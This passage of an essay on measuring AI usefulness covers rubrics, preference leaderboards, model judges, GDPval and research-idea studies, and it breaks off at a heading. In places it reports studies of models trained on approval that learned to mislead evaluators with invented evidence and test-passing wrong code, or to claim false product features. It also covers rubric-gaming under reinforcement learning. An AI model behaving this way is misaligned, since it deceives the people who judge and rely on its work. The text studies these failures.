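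Someone who plans to edit the work needs to know how long the repairs will take. Partial credit is only a rough guide, because mistakes that lose the same number of points can take very different amounts of time to fix. Changing a chart's title takes seconds, while somebody would have to notice the mistake in the pilot experiment and then run it again. A list of the criteria a model usually misses would help an editor more than the average score.

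Output that fails an evaluation may still help a person who only wants ideas. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A researcher who already knows how to design experiments could take one of those directions and ignore the rest of the output. That attempt would count as a failure in Epoch's pass rate, even if it saved the researcher a week.

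The standard also depends on who accepts the work. In Epoch's November round, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level expected of a contractor, but below the level Epoch expects of an employee.

Some tests measure acceptance directly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's paid work on the same project. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since scored 15.8%. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

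FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's change. A maintainer might reject working code because it is hard to read or does more than anyone asked for. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Models are improving quickly on work that is difficult to score, as well as on work with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. These findings are compatible with Epoch's results, because a model can meet more criteria every month and still miss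 at least one on every task.

### When the criteria miss what matters

Scoring an answer against a list of criteria can fail to measure how well its parts work together. In Epoch's October round, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to understand, while an Epoch designer made a simple, clear one. A rubric that gave points for a title, labels, a source and each useful comparison might have scored the cluttered chart higher. The rubric's author could add a criterion for clarity, but the grader would then have to make the overall judgement that the checklist was meant to replace.

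Some qualities are hard to turn into a criterion. One researcher whom Reif and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether a model's replies were empathetic, and asked how anyone could measure that. Another had noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet had different plots, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido. A grader marking one story at a time could give every story full marks and miss the repetition, which would be obvious to someone who wanted a hundred ideas for a children's book.

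### When experts disagree

Suppose a second gardener knows that the neighbours' plot has always been a meadow, and thinks a soil test deserves 3 points instead of 10. The positive points now total 13. Plan A, with its invented council rule, drops from 75% to 62%, while plan B, which leaves out the soil test, rises from 50% to 77%. The gardeners could agree on which criteria each plan meets and still disagree about which plan is better.

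Averaging the two experts' weights would give the soil test 6.5 points and put plan A narrowly ahead again, but this single ranking would hide that one of the experts rejects it. Reporting both rankings would show the neighbours that the choice depends on how likely the soil is to be contaminated, which they may be able to find out.

Evaluators can also keep only the criteria that experts agree on, as Arora and colleagues did for the 34 criteria they used to check GPT-4.1. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it removes the questions that experts disagree on, and those questions may be the reason someone wanted advice.

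### Training a model to satisfy the rubric

A rubric becomes less reliable once developers train models to score well on it. Zhou and Shbita point out that the developers of Tulu 3, a family of openly available models, trained them on data with the same structure as IFEval. A model trained this way may do well on familiar kinds of instructions and badly on new ones. Zhou and Shbita also cite a study by Dong and colleagues, in which IFEval scores fell by up to 61.8% after the researchers reworded or reordered the instructions. The drop could come from training on similar examples or from sensitivity to wording. Testing the models on new kinds of instructions would help to tell these explanations apart.

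Developers can also use a rubric's score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose the gardener adds 4 points for mentioning a relevant council rule and keeps the 5-point penalty for inventing one. Like the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, these points set a threshold. Mentioning a rule raises the expected score if the chance that the rule is real is above 5/9, or about 56%. A model trained on this rubric would learn to include rules even when it assigns them only a slightly better than even chance of being real. It would also learn to mention soil tests and summer watering in every plan, even for a rooftop garden of potted plants.

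Negative points for irrelevant advice would discourage some of this, but the gardener can't anticipate everything a model might learn to do. It is safer to have other people who haven't seen the rubric decide whether they would use the plans. If rubric scores rise during training but these people accept no more plans than before, the model is learning to satisfy the rubric without producing better plans.

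## Do preference votes and model judges measure usefulness?

An evaluator can show the neighbours two garden plans and ask which they would rather have, instead of writing a rubric. This is a preference comparison, a judgement of which of two outputs is better without an answer key. The neighbours know what they wanted from the plan, and they can reward qualities that no expert thought to list. But they vote after only reading the plans, without having followed either one for a summer.

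### Turning votes into a ranking

Counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Rankings of language models therefore often use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength u. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, it assumes that the chance of someone choosing an option is proportional to the option's strength:

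P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of their votes. Leaderboards usually convert strengths into ratings like those in chess, where a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. If R is a model's rating, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead is predicted to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of votes against the lower-rated model. The ranking program calculates the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the program puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared them.

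This prediction can fail when people want different things. Suppose a third of users rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. The formula gives all three models the same rating, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

Ratings also show only differences between models. Adding 500 points to every model's rating changes none of the predicted win rates, so the top model on a leaderboard could still give answers that help no one.

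### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Chatbot Arena is a public website that has collected preference votes since 2023. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and learns their names only after voting. The organisers analysed the prompts and votes in the paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) and announced the release of 100,000 votes for research.

Visitors can vote for either model, for a tie, or for "both are bad", which is the only way to record that neither answer was worth having. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that voters' standards have risen. The site is suited to studying this because many of its models stay the same while different people judge them over many months. If standards have risen, the number of "both are bad" votes reflects people's expectations as well as the quality of the answers.

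*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million comparisons of 243 models. It found that some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's strength because it was probably raised partly by chance.

The critics and the organisers disagree about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, though elsewhere they give about 50 points for twenty versions. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from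 50% to 51.6%. Arena expects this gain to disappear as new votes arrive.

The formula for the best of n ideas helps explain the disagreement. For the best of ten versions to beat their average by 100 points, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 65. Luck in the voting produces a much smaller spread. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would look about 14 points too strong. A much larger gain would have to come from real differences in how well voters like the versions. Publishing the best version would then be partly a real improvement, but a rival who tests only one version couldn't get it.

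Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap. A 17-point lead means winning only 52% of votes, but it can move a model several places, so small differences in rank are weak evidence of differences in quality.

Critics also say that developers can train models to suit the site's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tests. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the real leaderboard, but it suggests that training can raise a model's score on one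 test without making the model better in general.

Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena denies favouring large companies and says any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It also promised to mark retired models and to label the scores of some heavily pre-tested models as provisional until they receive 2,000 new votes.

### Confident wording and factual errors

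Training a model to please voters would be good if they could recognise useful answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined how different errors affect people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. A second group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

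The crowdworkers in the second group also had trouble judging errors separately from general quality. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different request, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse.

In another experiment, the researchers told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the wording was confident. They reported more errors than usual in the cautious answers, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This alone doesn't show that confident wording raised the quality ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence that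 tone affects how people judge facts.

This is a serious problem for partly unreliable output. A reading list that flags its doubtful titles might well lose the vote to one that presents every title with confidence. The study's error rates are out of date because its models are from 2023. But readers still can't spot a false statement in confident prose any more easily when a newer model writes it.

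### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model on human approval. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, using automatic rewards that imitated human judgements. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

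Thirty-five people had three minutes for each two-choice reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often people accepted wrong ones (the miss rate).

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
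|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward based on earlier evaluators' judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly more correct. On the reading questions, the trained models' arguments left people worse off than tossing a coin, which would have given a miss rate of 50%. The models supported wrong answers with invented evidence that was more convincing than before. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote.

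The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The problem came from what the reward measured, since a model that Wen and colleagues instead rewarded for being correct became more accurate and misled people much less often.

The models were small, and the tasks were deliberately difficult with short time limits, so the miss rates don't apply to current products. The researchers could detect the problem because the tasks had correct answers. The 2025 shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues later found a similar effect. Training small models for immediate user satisfaction made them claim far more often that products had features they lacked.

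### Professionals compare finished work

Voters with more expertise and more time should be harder to mislead. In *GDPval*, OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. One task is to write a procedure for handling reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The comparisons took more than an hour each on average.

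The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did so on accuracy. Appearance matters in professional work, but someone who needed reliable calculations might still have preferred GPT-5. Telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully and giving it detailed formatting instructions raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

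Scores have since risen a long way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that in April GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives only ratings that compare models with each other, and its September results for *GPT-6 Astra* include no GDPval score.

The most recent ratings come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses the same tasks and sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, which on the usual scale means it would beat DeepSeek's model about 82% of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder Full is 9 points behind the leader, well within the margin of error of about 26. Because the ratings are relative to another model, they don't measure how often a model matches a professional.

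### How much time would a better draft save?

*GDPval* also estimates the time an expert would save with the approach that Peters describes, trying a model once and doing the task by hand if the result is bad:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) · H

H is the time the task takes by hand (404 minutes on average), R is the time the expert spends reviewing (109 minutes on average), M is the model's working time, and w is the model's win rate without ties. The table shows how many times faster an expert would be with each model, so a figure below 1 means that the task takes longer with the model than by hand.

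| Model | Win rate | One try, then by hand | Trying until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 needed less than five minutes per task, about a ninetieth of the time a person took. But a single try with it would save an expert only about 11% of the total time, because reviewing the output and redoing failed work take up most of the time saved. A model as fast as GPT-5 has to win about 28% of the time to break even.

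The higher scores of 2026 would change this calculation. Suppose an expert accepts ties as well as wins, a model succeeds 85% of the time, and the model and the reviewer take as long as before. The expected time falls to about 174 minutes, which makes the expert 2.3 times as fast. Reviewing would take more than 60% of that time, so speeding up the review would help more than improving the model further.

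OpenAI did not time any experts using a model this way. It calculated the savings from separate estimates of working time, reviewing time and win rates. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise bad work and throw away everything that loses to the human version. When other experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, they most often judged the work usable but weaker than the human's. Keeping such work would save more time than the formula suggests. But the experts also judged about 3% of the losing entries catastrophic, for example because they gave a dangerously wrong diagnosis, and the formula leaves out the harm from such errors.

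### What a preference for a document leaves out

A professional who compares two finished documents doesn't have to use either one. A budget may look better than the alternative and still contain a mistake that shows up only when somebody spends the money. The comparison also doesn't measure anything a person learns by doing the work by hand.

An output can also win a comparison without being good enough to use, since both reports may be poor. When both are excellent, even the loser may be one that any client would accept. This may partly explain how models can match professionals in most GDPval comparisons but fail to meet Epoch AI's employee standard on any task, though the two tests also use different tasks.

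GDPval's tasks are less ill-defined than the work they come from. The prompts supply the full context, and the model has one attempt with no chance to ask questions. OpenAI also tried prompts less than half as long, which left out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A model will probably do worse than its main score for a client who has a vague idea and no supporting files.

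### Using a model as the judge

Paying a professional for more than an hour per comparison is expensive, so evaluators often use a model judge instead. They give it the request, the answers and instructions, and it grades the answers or picks a winner. An early example was MT-Bench, a 2023 set of open-ended questions with follow-ups. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, its developers used judges such as GPT-4 to approximate human preferences at a much lower cost.

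Model judges can favour an answer because of its position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a model whose answers always come first will appear much better than its rival. The evaluator can ask again with the order reversed and count a win only if both verdicts favour the same answer. This removes the advantage, but it doubles the number of judgments and produces many ties. In this example, if the two verdicts are independent, each model wins 21% of the comparisons and the other 58% are ties.

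Judges can also reward length. A reward model is a judge that developers train to predict human ratings. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a language model trained to score well with a reward model learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Evaluators can adjust scores for length, as OpenAI does for one health test in its GPT-6 Astra results. But this can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves. CriticGPT's longer critiques, for example, were less likely to leave out a serious bug.

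Model judges may also prefer their own writing. *GDPval* cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that language models recognise and favour their own output. Using a judge from another developer avoids the most direct form of this bias. The bias matters less when all the answers being compared come from the same model, as when OpenAI had GPT-5 choose the best of its four attempts at a GDPval task.

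Combining judges can help if they make different mistakes. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) divided the evaluation among three model judges, which examined the problem, the solution and the criteria, then shared notes before reaching a verdict. They were about as accurate as individual human annotators on practical puzzles and stories. Passing on only the most relevant notes cut the text they processed by 63% compared with an earlier system. But extra judges add little when they all make the same mistake. Iyengar found that eight judges often accepted the same wrong answers to mathematics problems.

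### When agreement with people is weak evidence

Evaluators usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader is therefore almost as good as another expert at predicting an expert's preference. But if most experts overlook the same kind of error, a judge that also misses it can still agree with them.

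The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how this can happen. They compared the students' verdicts with three ways of judging a program. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Compared with a student's verdict | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another student's verdict | 0.63 |
| Whether the program passed two simple tests | 0.59 |
| Whether the program was actually correct | 0.49 |

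An evaluator who chose a judge by how well it agreed with people would have picked the two simple tests over a perfect check of correctness. Using those tests as the reward raised approval by 14 points without making the programs much more correct.

Agreement is stronger evidence when people can easily see the quality in question. Tan and colleagues measured the variety of a model's ideas by sampling ten at each step, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating

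H = −Σ P(c) · log P(c)

where P(c) is the share of probability that falls in group c. The result is 0 if every idea means the same thing and rises as the ideas spread across more groups. On 50 puzzles about unusual uses for everyday objects, this measure matched people's judgements of variety better than four simpler measures did. People can tell whether ten ideas are different just by reading them, but reading is a much less reliable way to find out whether an improvised repair would hold.

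Evaluators can look for errors that people and model judges share by planting known mistakes in some of the answers, such as an invented council rule in a garden plan. If both the neighbours and the model judge still prefer the plan with the false rule, their agreement shows only that they both missed the mistake. This method works for facts that somebody can check in advance, but not for finding out whether the neighbours would still like the plan after a year of looking after the garden.

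## Do a model's ideas hold up when people try them?

A rating of an idea is a prediction of how well it will work. Testing that prediction requires carrying out the idea, which takes a lot of work, so most evaluations stop at the rating. The best-studied exception is research ideas, where researchers have rated a model's ideas, spent months carrying them out, and then rated the results.

### An early count of usable ideas

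In January 2023, Nuño Sempere published a much simpler test, *Can GPT-3 produce new ideas?* Sempere showed ChatGPT and a related model examples of three kinds of argument and asked for more. One was the saying that people who never miss a plane spend too much time at the airport. The others were that an institution mostly serves a purpose other than its official one, and that a custom that arose by accident may not be the best one. Sempere printed all fifty replies and concluded that the models could produce "somewhat original outputs" but were far from inventing new types of science.

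The lists were complete, so readers could make their own counts. One reader judged ten of the twenty variations on the airport saying mostly false, and only two both mostly true and mostly new. One of the two was that people who never get a parking ticket don't drive in enough unfamiliar places. Another reader picked out a different line, about never disagreeing with a family member.

The share of usable ideas depended on who judged them. The list also had overlapping entries, such as one about getting lost while travelling and another about getting lost while hiking. Sempere had no lists written by people for comparison, and nobody tested the advice by following it.

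### Experts rate research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared a model's research ideas with people's. They paid 49 researchers who study language technology to write one idea each. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, all about new ways of prompting language models. The program looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Another model then rewrote every idea in the same style to hide whether a person had written it.

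Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas on scales from 1 to 10. They also reviewed a third set, which one of the study's authors had picked by hand from the program's output.

| Average score | People's ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
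| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The model's ideas were more novel than the people's in every statistical test. But the people probably didn't give their best ideas. Most (37 of 49) came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility scores (0.10).

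### After a hundred hours of work

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of those topics, without learning its source. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

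| Average score | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas dropped significantly more in score than people's ideas did on all four scales. People's ideas ended up scoring higher on all four, but with only 43 projects, this final difference could be due to chance.

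Si and colleagues first checked whether the researchers had spoiled the model's ideas by changing them. Both groups made about three changes per idea, mostly to details such as the choice of test data. One of the model's ideas relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas hardly changed the results.

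Their main explanation is that the second group of reviewers had more to judge. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work. One wrote that the result would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the experiments, reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives. They also noticed weaknesses the first group had mostly overlooked, such as missing comparisons and high computing requirements.

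In effect, the first reviewers rated how good an idea would be if it worked. Its expected value also depends on the chance that it works:

expected value = P(works) · value if it works

An exciting idea that has a 20% chance of working and is worth 8 if it does has a lower expected value (1.6) than a duller one that has a 60% chance and is worth 5 (3.0).

This doesn't fully explain the fall in novelty scores, since running an experiment can't change whether somebody has had the idea before. Either the first reviewers were too generous or disappointing results made the second group harsher about everything.

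Luck may also account for part of the 1.9-point drop. The 24 model ideas in the follow-up had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the model's ideas in the earlier study averaged about 5.5. Some of the 24 probably had generous reviewers the first time and would have lost points in any second review. That might explain half a point of the drop.

The early ratings were also poor at identifying the best ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for people's ideas and −0.09 for the model's. These figures are imprecise because the groups were small and the reviewers disagreed, but they give little reason to trust an early score. Relying on early ratings is less of a problem for a café owner choosing a name, because customers will also judge the name on first impressions.

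The experiment covered one narrow kind of research and a model from 2024. A newer model might propose better methods, but reviewers would still have to guess whether the methods work.

### How newer models compare

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and asked for new proposals in four areas of computing. Eleven reviewers then compared 96 of these proposals with 96 papers that researchers published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation, 12 lower for feasibility and 20 lower for expected success. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers for presentation, soundness and contribution, but not for feasibility or expected success.

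The models had most trouble turning a problem into a method. Their proposals addressed the same problem as a published paper far more often than they used the same approach. Reviewers thought the proposals that matched no paper were the least likely to succeed, which suggests that few of them were good ideas everyone had missed.

The comparison favours the papers, because their authors had already done the work and could leave out what failed. The reviewers also attributed 86% of the proposals to AI, compared with 39% of the papers, so they were not really judging blind. None of the six models is among the strongest of 2026.

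Other studies tested ideas automatically. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for improving an AI system and then wrote the code to try them. The best of each model's 50 beat the original solution. Running the experiments was enough to identify the best idea, so the failures used up only computing time. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about behaviour and checks them against data. It found, for example, that the first people to reply to a post on a debating forum were about twice as likely to change the poster's mind. The pattern in the data is real, but it doesn't show that replying sooner would make anyone more persuasive.

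Explaining scientific observations remains difficult for language models. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), the best system, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 23 points below the reference hypotheses on easy tasks and 32 points below on hard ones.

Models also rarely predict that something will have no effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses based on questions from recent papers. In 0.8% of the papers, the original hypothesis was that something would have no effect. For 91% of those papers, none of the models made such a prediction.

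### When ten ideas amount to three

A list of ten ideas is less useful when some are duplicates. In the school project example, ten different ideas had an 89% chance of including a useful one. If only five of the ten are distinct, the chance falls to 67%, though the user still has to read all ten.

The entropy H that Tan and colleagues use to measure variety can be turned into an effective number of ideas:

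N = exp(H)

where H uses natural logarithms and each group's share of the list. Ten different ideas give N = 10. If six of the ten are the same and the other four are all different, N is only 3.4.

Grouping thousands of ideas by hand takes too long, so many studies use embeddings instead. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts a and b is

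cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. By this method, Si and colleagues found only about 200 distinct ideas among the 4,000 that the model had written on each topic in 2024. They counted two ideas as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8, and a different cut-off would have given a different number.

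Repetition can also affect a group even when each member benefits. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, with the option of requesting one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of requesting up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas made stories 8% more novel and 9% better on a scale that covered publishability and fit with the audience. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

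But the stories written with access to GPT-4's ideas were more alike. When writers had access to one idea, their stories' similarity to the others rose by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. This is a small increase, but it equals about a tenth of the full range of similarity scores among stories that people wrote alone. A writer might accept it in return for a better story, but a magazine editor would receive less varied submissions.

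### Do all models give the same answers?

Asking several models for ideas may not help much if they all suggest the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

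Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. The original study compared its similarity scores with those of pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically score about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. In one of the original experiments, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, so some repetition remains after allowing for the shared subject.

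Newer models also still compare time to a river. The metaphor appeared in 81% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 of these models. Among answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

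Other evidence suggests that some models produce more varied ideas than others. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as varied as those of human authors, while other models' hypotheses clustered together. Tan and colleagues found no steady increase in variety as models became larger or more recent. Epoch AI observed in November 2026 that even leading models tended to reuse existing ideas in its research tasks.

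Users can also ask for variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to choose something other models wouldn't, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Giving each request a different subject may work better. In one of the areas that Zhong and colleagues studied, assigning a topic to each proposal raised K2 Horizon's variety score from 49% to 83%, close to the 85% that published papers scored. The neighbours could ask for one garden plan for children, another for wheelchair users and a third for people who are away all August. More variety doesn't guarantee better ideas, though. With assigned topics, K2 Horizon's proposals came hardly any closer to what researchers went on to publish.

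### Is choosing harder than producing ideas?

A model can produce a thousand ideas for very little money. If a few of them are good, the hard part is finding them. One forum user who made this argument built a program that wrote three solutions to a problem, picked the most interesting, wrote three variations of it and repeated this for ten rounds. The program didn't arrive at a great idea. The user suspected that the model lacked the judgement researchers develop over decades, but acknowledged that the ideas themselves may have been too weak.

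The formula for the best of n ideas can show how much judgement matters. It assumed that the user can identify the best idea. If the user can only pick the idea with the highest rating, and both ratings and quality follow bell curves, the expected quality of the chosen idea is

μ + r · σ · m_n

where r is the correlation between the ratings and true quality. The table shows how far the chosen idea is expected to exceed an average one, in standard deviations.

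| Correlation between rating and quality | Chosen from 10 ideas | Chosen from 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.76 |
| 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A good judge choosing from ten ideas does better than a mediocre judge choosing from a hundred. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.1 with the ideas' actual quality, picking the top-rated idea out of a hundred is hardly better than picking one at random. Repeated ideas would make the longer list even less valuable.

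Language models have been mediocre judges of research. In the 2024 study, the best model judge agreed with the reviewers on which ideas were good 53% of the time, slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other. Bao and colleagues compared three newer models with 5,259 scientists, who rated hypotheses based on their own papers. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a moderately high score, while the scientists rated weak ones harshly. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences did much better, predicting those preferences more accurately than one reviewer's ratings predict another's.

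This suggests that models can learn expert taste. But in the 2025 experiment, expert ratings hardly predicted which ideas would succeed, so a model that copied those ratings perfectly would hardly predict success either. Better judgement also doesn't help when there are no good ideas to choose from. When Zhong and colleagues generated up to 17 times as many proposals, they still covered only a small part of what researchers went on to publish.

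Testing ideas avoids guessing, but each of the 43 research projects took about a hundred hours. A smaller trial can be a compromise. The neighbours can't spend a summer on each of ten garden plans, but they could try the watering rota from their favourite for two weeks and see who turns up.

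## Do people do better work with an unreliable model?

If the neighbours' watering rota works for two weeks, they still won't know whether the model helped, because they might have drawn up an equally good rota themselves. To find out, they would need to compare their results with those of similar people who didn't use a model. In a controlled trial, researchers make this kind of comparison by randomly choosing which people use the model, or which tasks they use it for.

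### Measuring usefulness without an answer key

Suppose a charity recruits forty groups of neighbours who want to start a garden. It picks twenty groups at random, gives them access to a model, and counts a year later how many gardens in each set of twenty are still in use. Nobody has to mark the model's answers. If the model invented a council rule and a group wasted a week on it, that group's result already reflects the lost week, along with the time the group spent writing prompts and checking replies.

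Without random assignment, keen gardeners might be the first to try a model, and their gardens would probably have done well anyway. The other twenty groups should also be free to use whatever they normally would, such as books and web searches. If the charity banned these, it would credit the model with help that the groups could have found elsewhere.

A trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong result. If it records only whether a garden survives the year, it could miss that the organisers gave up every weekend to maintain it. The findings also apply only to the model the groups used, which newer models will have replaced by the end of the year.

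### Ordinary users and GPT-3
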